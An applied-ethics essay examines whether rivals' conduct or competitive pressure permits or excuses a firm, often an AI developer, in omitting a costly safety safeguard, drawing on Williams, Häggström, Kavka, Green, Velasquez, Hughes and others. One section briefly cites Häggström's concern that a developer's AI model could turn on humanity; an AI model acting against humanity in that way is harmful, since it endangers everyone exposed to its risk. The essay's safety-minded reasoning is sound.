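Glover pays particular attention to side effects he calls spirals. When people sell a currency, for example, others lose confidence in it and sell too. One more seller may set off further sales, although nobody can predict where a spiral will start or how fast it will go. Skipping safeguards could spread through an industry in the same way, with each omission making the next look more normal.

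Glover concedes that side effects don't always settle the matter. A scientist with no influence, a large family and little chance of other work might do more good by taking the job. People would have noticed if Bertrand Russell had taken it. A developer with 30 million users is more like Russell. If it omits the safeguard, competitors can cite its example. If it installs the safeguard and publishes its death rate, users of competing products may start asking for those products' death rates. Glover writes that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

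The argument also holds only if the substitution is complete, which it rarely is. If 6 million users would leave, 6 of them will die whether or not the firm adopts the safeguard, but the safeguard would still prevent 16 deaths among the 24 million who would stay.

### George the chemist and the charge of self-indulgence

Some philosophers would reject the argument even if the substitution were complete. Bernard Williams, in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), describes a chemist called George who can't find work. George is in poor health, and his wife's job is straining the family, which has small children. An older colleague offers him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the post will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal.

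A utilitarian would tell George to take the job. Williams thinks this answer is wrong and traces it to the doctrine that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, which he calls negative responsibility. He thinks each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what others do. George's opposition to such weapons may be part of what his life is about. Expecting him to give it up because other people's plans have changed the calculation would alienate him from his own actions, and Williams calls this an attack on his integrity.

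Williams doesn't think integrity always takes priority. In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty Indians in a South American town. The soldiers' captain tells a visitor named Jim that he will free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one. Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, but denies that this is obvious.

Critics can call such refusals moral self-indulgence, meaning that the person keeps their own hands clean while others suffer the consequences. Williams considers the charge that Jim's refusal would be "self-indulgent squeamishness". He replies that critics who say this treat Jim's revulsion as just an unpleasant feeling, which would count for little against nineteen lives. But Jim experiences it as a judgement that shooting an innocent man is wrong, and calling him squeamish doesn't show that the judgement is mistaken.

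Glover finds this reply limited. He calls the view behind it the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. He thinks people can set aside some moral feelings without losing their integrity. For example, an atheist who grew up going to church may feel guilty for staying in bed on Sunday, and he is right to ignore the feeling. Glover also objects that the principle relies on a common belief he doubts, that causing a bad result is worse than knowingly allowing it.

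Glover also retells a story from Dostoevsky in which an angel starts pulling a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire with an onion, because she once gave one to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. If Jim said that he simply couldn't bring himself to shoot, Glover would see a fine trait with too strong a hold on him. But if Jim explained that he had read an interesting article by Bernard Williams and had to keep his integrity even at the cost of nineteen lives, Glover thinks the onion story would apply.

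A firm could be guilty of the same thing. Suppose it refuses to sell a product that kills people, so it withdraws the product. All 30 million users go to its rivals, and 30 of them die. If the firm had instead installed the safeguard and lost 6 million users, its own product would have killed 8 people and the rivals' products 6. A firm that cared only about not killing anyone itself would withdraw the product, and 16 more people would die. We might admire its scruples, but, as Glover says, admiring someone's character doesn't commit us to thinking that they acted rightly.

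The charge doesn't work against a firm that stays and installs the safeguard, since 16 people are alive because of it. The duty not to harm therefore needs some concern for what happens to users after they leave. Without it, shutting down would look like the firm's best way to fulfil that duty.

### Whether a firm has integrity to protect

Williams's argument is about people who identify with their deepest commitments. A company can't build a life around a cause or feel alienated from its decisions, but its founders and employees can. An engineer who has to ship a product without a safeguard may be in much the same position as George, and a decent employer would take this into account.

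But it would be strange to make the firm's integrity the main reason for the safeguard. Williams remarks that George's wife has some reason to care about his integrity, while the Indians have no interest in Jim's. The users are more like the Indians, because they want to survive and the firm's moral self-image is of no use to them.

A company can have integrity in the plainer sense of doing what it says it will do. Outsiders rely on it to do so, and it therefore owes this duty to the people to whom it has given its word.

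### Promises about safety

If the firm has told its users that it will install the safeguard, that promise is a second reason it owes them the safeguard. Its rivals' conduct doesn't affect this duty unless the promise mentioned it. On the ordinary view of promises, the total outcome doesn't affect the duty either. J. J. C. Smart, who wrote the other half of the book with Williams, disagrees. He finds the obligation to keep promises too artificial to be an ultimate moral principle, and as an act utilitarian he thinks people should keep a promise when doing so has the best consequences. But even he would count the harm to people who chose the product because they believed the firm.

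A promise can also make premise 1 false in the shared-risk case. Suppose the firm announced that it would adopt the safeguard whatever its rivals did, and they all then refused. Spending the $100m would still not advance the collective goal, but the firm may already have benefited from its promise, since engineers may have joined because of it and legislators may have put off a bill.

If a firm has promised to spend $100m a year on a safeguard that doesn't work, the people who received the promise could release it, and they might be glad to if the firm offered to spend the money on something that worked. But the firm can't release itself. It should at least say publicly that it wants to change the promise, explain why, and offer something in return. If it quietly drops the safeguard, it wrongs the people who relied on the promise, even if the safeguard was useless.

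Users in the mixed case would have less reason to release the firm from its promise, because the safeguard protects their lives. Much also depends on what the firm said, since a company that tells the public only that it takes safety seriously has promised very little.

### Risk without consent

The firm could try to get its users' consent by telling them that the product kills one user in a million each year and that a safer version would cost $3.33 more. Someone who knew this and still chose the cheaper version would have a weaker complaint than someone who learned about the risk from a newspaper. A clause in the terms of service wouldn't weaken users' complaints much, because hardly anyone reads the terms. The firm also has no practical way to ask pedestrians for their consent.

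*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) applies this thought to AI developers. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it starts to rise and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which was then about to release GPT-5. He believes that advanced AI could kill everyone, and that Altman has more reason for restraint than the driver because far more lives are at stake, nobody can reliably estimate the probability, and Altman, unlike the driver, hasn't asked the people he would put at risk.

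On this view, a developer owes restraint to everyone it puts at risk. The duty doesn't depend on how things turn out, just as a driver who jumps his car without asking his passengers wrongs them even if it lands safely.

Häggström sees a difficulty in requiring everyone's consent. He cites Sven Ove Hansson's point that if each person had a veto, no project affecting large numbers of people could go ahead, but that anything less isn't really informed consent, because individuals can't opt out. Häggström therefore settles for democratic consent. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed, and says nothing like this exists. He concludes that the leading companies are acting impermissibly as long as they can't give meaningful guarantees of safety.

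One reply is that declining to build AI is risky too. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that someone would accept in return for the benefits of AI. His own is 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström objects to applying such a figure to each release separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 of them. Likewise, five developers that each accept a 2% risk together impose a risk of about 9.6%, close to that in the shared-risk case.

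The reply becomes stronger if it also takes rivals into account. Suppose the taxi's brakes have failed and it is already rolling towards the gap. The driver thinks that accelerating gives everyone a better chance than doing nothing. He needn't wait for unanimous permission, because staying safely on the bank is no longer possible. Similarly, a developer who believes that others will build dangerous systems anyway can argue that if its careful participation lowers the total risk, people have reason to accept it, even though nobody asked them.

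This is probably the best answer to Häggström, but it rests on a prediction that is hard to check and made by someone with a lot to gain. Häggström lists the belief that someone else will do it among the causes of the companies' behaviour, and adds that explaining conduct doesn't excuse it. Even if the prediction is right, it supports building the system but not leaving out the safeguard, just as the driver who accelerates to save his passengers has no reason to unfasten their seat belts. A firm might say that it can stay in the race only by cutting such costs, but then its defence is competitive pressure, and the lack of consent still counts against it.

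How far Häggström's argument applies also depends on where the danger comes from. He is worried that a particular company's model will turn on humanity. If the 9.6% combines five separate risks, one from each developer's systems, then a developer that made its own systems safe would cut the total to about 7.8% without any help. Premise 2 would be false, and the people at risk could demand the safeguard from that developer alone. In the shared-risk case, people can still complain that five firms are endangering them without permission. But a lone safeguard wouldn't resolve this complaint, since they would be in just as much danger and still have no say. The complaint gives the firm more reason to support a democratic decision about the risk than to spend $100m on its own.

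### Taking part in a collective wrong

The firm might also have a reason not to join in what its rivals are doing, whether or not refusing helps anyone. Christopher Kutz gives the best-known defence of this kind of reason in *Complicity* (2000). Levine reports in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that Kutz starts from two assumptions most of us grow up with. We think we are accountable for a harm only if we made a difference to it, and only if we could have controlled whether it happened. But groups do terrible things even when no single member made a difference or could have controlled what happened. Kutz holds that people are accountable for what they intentionally take part in, even if the result would have been the same without them.

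If this applied to the five firms, premise 1 would also be false in the shared-risk case. The lone firm would have a duty to the potential victims of a disaster not to be one of the companies that endangered them. This duty wouldn't depend on whether the firm's contribution made a difference, but it would require a collective wrong for the firm to take part in.

Whether Kutz's principle applies depends on what the firms are doing together. *Complicity* distinguishes harms that people jointly intend from harms that result from many people acting without a common plan, as with much environmental damage. Five competitors trying to beat one another are closer to the second case. They would move towards the first if they agreed to skip the safeguard, or campaigned jointly against a law requiring it. Philosophers disagree about how far complicity extends. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity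 in collective wrongdoing*, accepts Kutz's principle as a starting point but argues for expanding it.

Kutz's view applies more clearly inside a single company. The managers, engineers and salespeople who release a product without its safeguard are working on a shared project. One of them may be easy to replace, and so make no difference to whether the product ships, but on Kutz's view that person is still accountable for the deaths the product causes.

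Even if the five firms' conduct counts as a collective wrong, complicity is a weak reason for the lone firm to spend $100m. Even with the safeguard, the firm would still be competing in the race that produces the danger. It could separate itself from its rivals' conduct more cheaply by publishing what it knows about the risk and supporting a law against it, which would also be more likely to help the people in danger.

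### Dividing the cost

So far the firm has had to buy the whole safeguard or nothing. Suppose instead that it can buy two parts separately. One costs $60m and provides all the protection for users, and the other costs $40m and serves only the collective goal. The duties not to harm users and not to put them at risk without consent support buying only the first part, because the second prevents no user deaths. The first part saves 20 lives, at a cost of $3m per life. If 6 million users leave, the cost rises to $3.75m per life.

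The $40m is then a smaller shared-risk case. If the four rivals refuse to add the second part, the firm's $40m achieves nothing, and the firm can use the original argument against paying it. The firm could still be obliged to pay if it had promised the whole safeguard. Otherwise, it only needs to be ready to add the second part if enough rivals do.

A firm that wants to save money has a motive to exaggerate the share of the cost that serves the collective goal. Many costs serve both that goal and the firm's users, such as the salaries of a team that looks for every kind of dangerous behaviour. One way to divide these costs is to find the lowest cost of reducing users' deaths to ten a year. The firm owes its users that amount, and only the rest belongs to the collective goal. If no safeguard costing less than $100m would protect users to that level, the firm owes the full $100m, even though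 part of what it buys is useless to them.

When firms do what they owe their own users, the collective goal also becomes easier to reach. A firm that has spent the $60m needs to spend only $40m more to do its part. Since a pivotal contribution saves it $160m, it gains on average if its chance of being pivotal is above 25%, down from 62.5% before. If each rival decides independently and is between 50% and about 92% likely to add the second part, the firm's chance of being pivotal is above 25%.

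If the safeguard can't be divided and all five firms have users like these, each firm owes its own users the whole safeguard. When all five fulfil that duty, the risk of a disaster falls to 2%, even though none of them has made a sacrifice for the collective goal.

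## Whether competitive disadvantage makes it permissible to go without the safeguard

A firm that cites competitive pressure may claim that its rivals' conduct makes it permissible to leave out the safeguard, even if it would otherwise have a duty to pay for it. This claim is stronger than saying that the firm acts wrongly but should be excused. It requires a reason why the rivals' conduct changes what the firm owes to other people.

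### Hobbes on conscience and action

The usual source is a passage in *Leviathan* (1651) on what Hobbes calls laws of nature, which are rules such as keeping agreements, repaying kindness and not claiming more than one's share. He thinks people must generally follow these rules to live in peace. The rules always bind in conscience, so everyone must want them to take effect and sincerely try to follow them, but they do "not always" bind in action. Someone who kept all his promises where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others, and procure his own certain ruin", and the rules cannot require that because their purpose is to preserve people.

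The exemption covers only someone who faces ruin among people who all break the rules, whereas many firms that complain about competitors stand to lose just part of their profit. It ends once a person has "sufficient security" that others will comply, because anyone who still refuses to comply "seeketh not peace, but war". It also leaves the duty of conscience in place. A developer that is glad of its rivals' carelessness because it can then save $100m by omitting the safeguard breaks that duty, even if the omission itself is permitted.

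Hobbes is stricter about agreements. He thinks that when no power can enforce an agreement, good reason for distrust between the parties makes it void, but only if that reason arose after they agreed. Whatever did not stop a person from promising should not stop him from performing. A developer that signed a joint pledge knowing its rivals were unreliable therefore cannot cite their unreliability later. Hobbes also thinks it is reasonable to perform if the other side already has, because nobody survives without allies, and a person who openly says he will cheat them whenever it benefits him can find allies only among people who misjudge him.

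Someone also has to decide whether a firm really faces ruin. Hobbes remarks that "no man is a fit arbitrator in his own cause", so a developer that claims to face ruin should expect to show its accounts to an outsider.

### Kavka on defensive violations

In *When Two 'Wrongs' Make a Right* (1983), Kavka turns the passage into an argument about business. He treats much of morality as a system of mutual constraints, in which each person gives up the freedom to lie, steal and attack, and usually gains more from other people's restraint than they lose. Someone who breaks the rules to get ahead of people who keep them commits an offensive violation, which is unfair. A defensive violation aims only to avoid the disadvantage of keeping rules that others break. Kavka thinks defensive violations are often permissible, especially when vital interests are at stake, and that people who broke the rule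 first have no right to complain. He gives the example of two distrustful rivals in a stalled lift, each pointing a loaded gun at the other. Doing this is normally wrong, but each man may continue for as long as the other does.

Kavka's first business case is a manufacturer who sells widgets to a foreign government. His life's work and that of many loyal employees depend on these sales. New officials demand bribes, which companies from other countries would gladly pay. The manufacturer's own country does not ban foreign bribery, and pulling out would not reduce corruption. Kavka says the manufacturer may pay the bribes.

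The case resembles that of Lockheed, whose president, Carl Kotchian, authorised payments to Japanese officials to help sell the company's TriStar airliner. Kotchian argued that American law did not forbid the payments at the time and that Lockheed's competitors accepted the system.

Kavka's other example is Italian corporate tax. Companies reported 30 to 70% less profit than they had made, and the tax authorities treated the reported figure as an opening bid. The manager of an American bank's Italian subsidiary refused to understate its profits, so the bank paid more than its fair share. Kavka grants that we may admire the manager's honesty, but he thinks morality surely did not require it.

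But he says, following Hobbes, that a firm cannot plead self-defence if an effective authority already punishes violations, or if the firm is so large or dominant that its competitors' misconduct does not threaten it. No authority polices the five developers, but they may be too large to make the plea. A developer with yearly profits of $1bn would lose a tenth of them to the safeguard, which would not ruin it. Kavka adds that a company's right to defend itself comes from the owners and employees whose lives its collapse would seriously damage, since the company has no significant right to survive for its own sake. Engineers whom a competitor would hire within weeks would lose less than the widget maker's workers.

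The most important restriction here concerns who the violation harms. In Kavka's examples, the victims are mainly people who break the same rule. The gunman endangers another gunman, and the widget maker's bribe takes a contract away from other bribers. If the lift were full of children who could die in a shoot-out, Kavka thinks it would be highly debatable whether either man would be justified in keeping his gun raised. What the violator stands to lose by complying must outweigh the harm to innocent bystanders and the unfairness to competitors who still comply.

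Kavka applies this to Company X, which is under pressure from an unscrupulous competitor, Y, and is considering deceptive advertising for a dangerous product. The advertising would harm consumers and put an honest competitor, Z, at a serious disadvantage. X's owners and employees might be able to cope if the company failed, and X could try suing Y. Kavka concludes that X would be wrong to go ahead.

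A firm that leaves out the safeguard in the mixed case is in a worse moral position than Company X, because each year 20 of its users will die whom the safeguard would have saved. These users have broken no rule and are not competing with anyone. The rivals whose conduct is supposed to justify leaving out the safeguard lose at most some sales.

In the shared-risk case, by contrast, not paying harms no bystander, and there is no complying rival to treat unfairly. The firm may still have some duty to pay, perhaps because Woodard is right that playing one's part in a good pattern is a reason in itself. If so, a firm in real danger of collapse could use Kavka's argument to set that duty aside. The plea of competitive pressure is therefore strongest in this case, but the firm also needs it least here because it can already argue that paying would change nothing.

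Kavka also worries about imitation. A defensive violator free-rides on everyone who still complies, and each new violation may push others to follow until the practice collapses. He therefore says that leaders and trend-setters in business have a special responsibility to follow the rules. The leading developer in a field has the weakest claim to Kavka's permission to violate defensively, because competition is least likely to ruin it and other firms are most likely to copy it.

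He even has doubts about Lockheed. News of the bribes eventually led to the removal of some high Japanese officials, and Lockheed might have achieved something similar by refusing to pay and disclosing the demands early. A developer under pressure can also tell the public which safeguards its rivals are leaving out, instead of quietly matching them.

### "Everyone's doing it"

Ronald Green offers a more detailed test in *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?* (1991), with five prima facie conditions for deciding when the prevalence of undesirable conduct justifies joining in. The table outlines them. For the five developers, joining in means leaving the safeguard out, and abstaining means installing it.

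| Condition | Shared-risk case, every rival refusing | Mixed case |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining would unavoidably do serious harm to the agent or to people the agent is responsible for | Only if $100m a year threatens the firm | Only if $100m a year and the loss of users threaten the firm |
| Joining in does not itself do undue harm to others | Met | Not met, because 20 more users die each year |
| Joining in does not encourage others to do the same | Met, because the rivals have already refused for good | Doubtful, especially for a leading firm |
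| Abstaining would not discourage others from the conduct | Met, because nothing the firm does will move its rivals | Doubtful, because users may ask rivals for the same protection |
| Abstaining would unavoidably do others more harm than joining in | Only if displacement raises the risk | Only if enough users leave for more dangerous products |

The mixed case fails because of the direct harm it involves, unless abstaining would do even more harm. That would happen if more than 12 million users left for products that kill two users in a million. A firm that expected this would have a serious argument for keeping its product as it is, but it would have to produce evidence about its users and the death rates of its rivals' products.

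A rich firm may fail the test even in the shared-risk case, where its payment would be wasted, because paying $100m would do it no serious harm. Green's conditions apply to conduct that is undesirable to begin with, so the firm can still argue that it has no good reason to pay, but not that competition forces it to go without the safeguard.

In Green's paper, economic hardship is unavoidable if every way of escaping it would lead to the greater hardship of going out of business. Suppose, in the mixed case, that each of the 30 million users pays $20 a year and that the firm's other costs are fixed at $450m, leaving a profit of $150m. The safeguard would reduce this to $50m. If 6 million users also left, revenue would drop from $600m to $480m and the firm would lose $70m a year, which might well put it out of business. But it could cover the loss by charging each of the remaining 24 million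 users $2.92 more, if the increase did not drive many more away. By the US Department of Transportation's figure, the protection is worth about $9.47 a year to each user. The firm would have to try this increase before calling its ruin unavoidable.

Green contrasts his approach with a simpler one from the philosopher Kurt Baier. If others will bring about the evil consequences anyway, Baier wrote, "there is no reason why I should make a sacrifice". This is close to premise 3. Green is not sure that Baier considers what would follow if the conduct became public knowledge and so worked as a rule anyone could rely on. He makes a similar point about Williams's example of Jim, whom the captain asks to shoot one captive to save nineteen. Green thinks Williams overlooks how giving in would encourage people who want to use others as agents of violence.

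If a rule let developers drop their users' protection whenever competitors did, one reckless firm could release the whole industry from its duties by breaking them first. A rule that let firms skip payments certain to achieve nothing would be less dangerous, though firms could abuse it too.

Richard De George's reply, *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991), begins by observing that children often try the "everybody's doing it" argument on their parents, without success. He adds that Abraham knew better than to try it on God. Abraham asked God to spare Sodom and Gomorrah if ten just men lived there, and did not claim that anyone was just for doing what everyone else did. This is a good answer to a manager who thinks a local habit of bribery justifies paying bribes. It is a weaker objection to Green, because his conditions concern the effects of joining in or abstaining, and a universal practice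 can still fail them.

In his answer to De George in *Everyone's Doing It*, Green (1991) refers readers to his interpretation of Kant's first formulation of the categorical imperative as a legislative metaphor. If a person choosing how to act is like a lawmaker, the firm should ask what it would permit every developer in its position to do. A lawmaker who could bind all five firms would require the safeguard. If the law could reach only one of them, the lawmaker might excuse that firm from useless payments but would have no reason to let it endanger its own users.

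### Velasquez and companies with no authority above them

Manuel Velasquez reached a more sweeping conclusion in *International Business, Morality, and the Common Good* (1992). He argued that, without an international enforcement agency, multinational companies in competition cannot be said to have a moral obligation to contribute to the international common good, for example by protecting the ozone layer or avoiding the greenhouse effect. He found this conclusion deplorable and therefore called for such an agency. His argument applies only if the companies do not interact repeatedly and have no effective way of signalling that they are reliable.

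The argument begins with the claim that nobody has moral obligations in Hobbes's state of nature, where no common power protects those who do their part from those who don't. Multinationals have no common power above them either, so they are in a state of nature with respect to the global common good. A company that contributed to that good would only leave itself open to exploitation by the others.

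The philosopher Thomas Donaldson rejected similar arguments about states because states do cooperate. Velasquez grants that much cooperation is possible among nations, but replies that some crucial kinds of cooperation will not occur among multinationals.

The claim about Hobbes is open to doubt, as Velasquez acknowledges in his notes. He assumes what he takes to be the popular interpretation, and he mentions scholars who think Hobbes did recognise moral obligations in the state of nature. *The Domestic Analogy Revisited*, an essay on Hobbes and international order, draws on recent historical scholarship according to which using "Hobbesian" as a synonym for "realist" is a distortion. On Hobbes's own wording, a company with no authority above it would still be bound in conscience to want a common arrangement and to try sincerely to reach one.

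Velasquez says he wants to explore what follows from the claim even if Hobbes never made it. But then the claim needs some other defence, and it seems to rule out too many obligations. If the lack of an enforcer removed every obligation, a company selling medicine in a country without working courts would have no duty to keep poison out of the medicine. Velasquez applies his conclusion only to common goods, which is more plausible. That narrower conclusion does not permit a firm in the mixed case to leave its own users unprotected.

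John Fleming's *Alternative Approaches and Assumptions* (1992), one of two replies published alongside his paper, calls the conclusion "disturbing". Fleming's notes cite a Business Roundtable report whose title describes corporate ethics as "a prime business asset". A similar, familiar argument is that the world's press watches multinationals closely and that a company loses customers once people think it unethical. This may give a firm a motive to contribute, but it doesn't establish an obligation, and the motive is weak where customers can't tell which companies have paid.

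Walter Gulick's *International Business and the Common Good* (1992) calls Velasquez's paper persuasive but describes multinationals as increasingly escaping government control by playing governments off against one another. If so, they are partly responsible for the lack of an authority over them. A developer that threatens to move abroad whenever a country proposes a safety law can hardly say that it owes the public nothing because no law binds its rivals.

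### Whether a few large developers fit the argument

Velasquez's provisos exclude two ways rivals can cooperate without an enforcer. He cites the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who studied how cooperation can develop when the same players meet repeatedly, and the economist Robert Frank, who argued that people's emotions can show that they are trustworthy.

Repetition can make cooperation pay even in a true prisoner's dilemma. Take the version of the example in which each safeguard lowers the yearly risk by 1.6 percentage points. If all five firms adopt, each has an expected cost of $140m a year. A firm that drops out has an expected cost of only $72m that year, because the risk rises to just 3.6%, so it gains $68m. If its rivals respond by dropping out for good, its cost rises to $200m a year and it loses $60m in every later year. Let d be the value that the firm places today on a dollar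 it expects next year, allowing for the chance that the rivalry will have ended by then. The firm does at least as well by staying in if

60d/(1−d) ≥ 68

This holds when d is about 0.53 or more, which is not demanding for a firm that expects to be in business for years. But if its rivals take two years to notice that it has dropped out, it gains $68m twice before they respond, and d must be at least 0.73.

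The AI industry could fail this condition if developers expect the race to end soon. If a firm sees only an even chance of facing the same rivals next year, because one of them may have won by then, d can't be higher than 0.5, and the threat of losing future cooperation is too weak. Otherwise, developers who release one system after another to the same customers do interact repeatedly, so Velasquez's assumption that they don't is false in their case.

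The other assumption, that firms can't signal reliability, is only partly true. Rivals can read a developer's published policies, test its products and talk to engineers who have left. But they can learn less about the tests a company runs before release, and the chemical industry's experience with Responsible Care gives reason to distrust firms' own reports. Outside inspectors could supply much of the missing evidence, so a developer that turns them away can't also claim it has no way to show good faith.

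Velasquez's argument therefore doesn't excuse a small group of developers who watch one another, unless they are close to the end of the race. But it doesn't follow that any of them must keep paying for the safeguard alone, because the prospect of future cooperation is a reason to pay only if rivals might respond.

The chance that rivals will follow can justify installing the safeguard first. Suppose that one firm in the shared-risk case installs it alone for a year, at a cost of $100m. If all its rivals install it the next year and keep it, the firm will be $60m a year better off from then on. With a discount factor (d) of 0.9, that gain is worth $540m today, so the firm breaks even if the chance of their following is about 18.5%. Society would break even at a chance well below 1%. If nobody follows, the firm can stop, and after several failed attempts it has little reason to try again.

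### When rivals break a law

Kavka notes that if a law already requires the safeguard and some firms ignore it, a defensive violation may itself be illegal, which complicates its moral status. In *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure*, Robert Hughes doubts that fair play can solve this problem. A firm that breaks the law is unfair to competitors who obey it, but theories based on fair play don't clearly explain why a firm should obey when that makes it a victim of competitors who don't.

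Hughes's own answer rests on two broadly Kantian premises: that rights to money, land and most other resources depend largely on law, and a limited form of Kant's universal law test. Suppose a shop hides some of its cash income from the tax authorities, purely to avoid losing out to competitors who do the same. Hughes says tax evasion is theft from the public, so members of the public could steal from the shop on the same principle, to avoid being victims themselves. The shop would have no standing to complain. But no business can be indifferent to whether people respect its property, so the shop can't consistently endorse the principle it acts on. He concludes that it must pay its taxes even if doing so bankrupts it.

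The argument covers laws that directly settle who may use which resources, unless they are plainly unjust. Hughes includes laws on overtime pay, taxi licences and air pollution. He extends the argument to safety regulations because everyone needs to know what precautions they can reasonably expect from others, and the law has to specify this where general moral principles leave it unclear. A firm must therefore obey safety regulations even when its competitors don't.

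Hughes allows some exceptions. Domestic workers who earn barely enough to live on and have no other possible source of income may evade income tax if they would die as a result of paying it. A law also stops binding when a custom that the whole community accepts has replaced it. Ranchers in Shasta County, California, for example, were justified in following their own norms about who builds and maintains fences, regardless of the statute.

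Hughes explains the Italian tax case in the same way. He and Kavka both permit the Italian companies to understate their profits, Kavka as a defensive violation and Hughes because custom has changed the rule. They could disagree about an industry in which many firms cheat but the public still expects them to comply. Kavka might let a firm that is about to fail cheat too, if no innocent person would suffer much. Hughes would not, because a pattern of lawbreaking among firms is not a custom.

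His remaining exception is for laws that organise useful but inessential cooperation. If one removal company speeds up its deliveries by ignoring one-hour parking limits, its competitors may do the same to protect their position. Removal companies need places to park, but their business doesn't depend on the fairest and most efficient use of the kerb.

A law requiring the safeguard would be a safety regulation, and much more important than a parking rule. In the mixed case, Hughes's view sensibly implies that the firm must obey and protect its users even if its rivals don't. In the shared-risk case, his view seems to imply that the firm must spend $100m a year even when four lawbreaking rivals have made its safeguard useless. That is harder to accept, though easier than the same demand would be without a law. Hughes points out that law-abiding firms may be able to sue a lawbreaker, lobby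 for stricter enforcement or organise a boycott. A firm that obeys can do these things without hypocrisy, and if they work, its safeguard will become useful.

### Where no law exists

Hughes's argument does not imply that firms should act as though a law existed. Until some authority decides which safeguard is necessary, how many firms need it and who must pay, no rule entitles anyone to the lone firm's $100m. This is one reason a firm that wants clear obligations should want legislation.

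But he treats safety law as a more precise statement of a duty people already have to respect one another's safety. Where that duty is already clear, the lack of a statute makes little difference, so the firm in the mixed case can tell that something is wrong without a regulator.

The universal law test can also help where there is no statute. Suppose the builders of the firm's new office leave out the fire doors because cheaper builders do. The firm would object, whatever other builders do, because its own staff will work there. It therefore can't consistently use its rivals' conduct as a reason to leave its own users unprotected. Now suppose the builders leave out a sprinkler system that would work only if the neighbouring buildings helped to pay for a larger water main, which they have refused to do. The firm would object to being charged for sprinklers that don't work, so it can consistently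 refuse to buy a safeguard that would be useless because other firms won't contribute.

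## Whether competitive pressure excuses a firm that has done wrong

When the firm in the mixed case leaves out the safeguard, 20 of its users who would otherwise have lived die each year. If its rivals' conduct doesn't make the omission permissible, the firm has wronged those users. It can still ask people not to blame it, on the grounds that a decent firm under the same pressure would probably have left out the safeguard too.

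In the shared-risk case, a firm that refuses to make a useless payment probably hasn't done anything wrong, so it has less need of an excuse. It would need one if it had promised to pay, or if a firm can have a duty to contribute even when its contribution changes nothing.

### How a market can resemble the state of nature

Blaming someone seems unfair when doing the right thing would have been too demanding. As a rough test, Silver and Garofalo suggest asking whether we would hope to escape blame in the same position. They doubt that competition counts as duress or calls for self-defence, because those involve an immediate threat, while a firm in a competitive market is always insecure. Hobbes's state of nature seems a better model to them.

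On their reading, someone can be in the state of nature with some people and not with others. Soldiers in a civil war share an authority with their own side but not with the enemy. An authority ends it by making rules, enforcing them and so keeping people generally secure. Until then, someone who breaks a moral rule has an excuse on two conditions:

- (a) they have no assurance that others will follow the rules that protect them;
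- (b) they must break the rule to avoid a setback that would probably leave them unable to satisfy their vital interests.

A person's vital interests include staying alive and having what they need for a life worth living, but not the wish to avoid being taken advantage of.

Condition (a) can hold even though firms have governments above them, because governments protect firms from arson and fraud but not from ruin. A firm can lose all its customers in a price war, and no official will prosecute the winner. Silver and Garofalo compare this to a government that makes people fight for survival to entertain the public. Those people would still be in a state of nature even if there were rules about how they may fight.

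This describes firms' insecurity well, but it doesn't fit condition (a) very well. A competitor that wins customers by charging less hasn't broken any rule that protects the firm. In the mixed case, the rivals do break a moral rule by leaving out the safeguard, but that rule protects their users.

### Why most people inside a firm can't use the excuse

Most employees and owners don't meet condition (b). If their company fails, they can look for other work, and in many countries the state offers unemployment benefits and training. Silver and Garofalo therefore disagree with Kavka about the widget maker who would lose his life's work. They think that counting the success of someone's company as a vital interest stretches the idea too far. They make an exception for very poor communities that the state fails to protect.

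In *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure*, Hughes considers the loss of a job or a business serious, but he assumes that a business can normally fail without its owners or employees dying.

An employee may have a different excuse. Silver and Garofalo allow that an engineer may be under duress if a manager tells her to ship the product without the safeguard or be fired. Her excuse would be stronger if she had no savings and a sick child. It would not excuse the executive who gave the order. Likewise, an excuse for the firm would not excuse the people who carried out its policy.

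### What the excuse assumes about firms

If these people can't use the Hobbesian excuse, only the firm itself could. Some scholars think it makes no sense to excuse a firm, because a firm is a legal fiction or a web of contracts and can't do wrong. Others think that "the firm is responsible" is shorthand for saying that its shareholders or employees are, most of whom lack the excuse.

The excuse therefore requires a third view, that a firm can be a moral agent in its own right. Defenders of this view point out that companies have their own aims and ways of making decisions. They also describe cases where a company has surely done wrong even though each person in it may have acted justifiably. Most defenders apply the view only to firms with many employees or a complex structure, so a sole trader couldn't use the excuse.

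Silver and Garofalo take no side in this debate, but they argue that agency isn't enough. The firm's survival must also matter morally for the firm's own sake, and many people who believe in corporate agency deny that it does, because companies can't feel pain. A minority disagree, including Donaldson, who grants companies a right to exist, and Silver, who has argued elsewhere that they meet several theories' criteria for moral status. Kavka based a company's right to self-defense on its members' rights, but Silver and Garofalo reply that the members' vital interests aren't at stake.

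The excuse is weakest where it treats a firm's survival like a person's. We might not blame a drowning man who grabs someone else's life jacket, because he will die without it. But when a company closes, its engineers can find other jobs and another company can buy its software. Even if the firm's survival has some value of its own, in the mixed case that value must be weighed against the lives of the 200 people who die because the firm leaves out the safeguard to stay in business for ten more years.

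Silver and Garofalo add that even if firms have no excuse, the public may lack the standing to blame them. People who would have done the same in the firm's place are hypocrites if they condemn it. The public also set up the competitive market and benefits from its low prices. Silver and Garofalo think this is equivalent to firms having an excuse. That seems too strong, because standing depends on who is blaming the firm. A rival that paid for the safeguard and lost money could do so without hypocrisy. The family of a dead pedestrian who never used the product has a better claim to blame the firm than a customer who wanted the cheapest version.

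### How large a loss has to be

About half of new American businesses fail within five years, so an excuse available to any firm under threat could cover a lot of misconduct. To limit the excuse, Silver and Garofalo borrow the idea of competitive disadvantage from research on business strategy. On their account, a firm has an excuse only if the wrong was necessary to avoid a net disadvantage, after counting its strengths elsewhere. The firm must show that a reasonable management team would not have seen a less harmful alternative.

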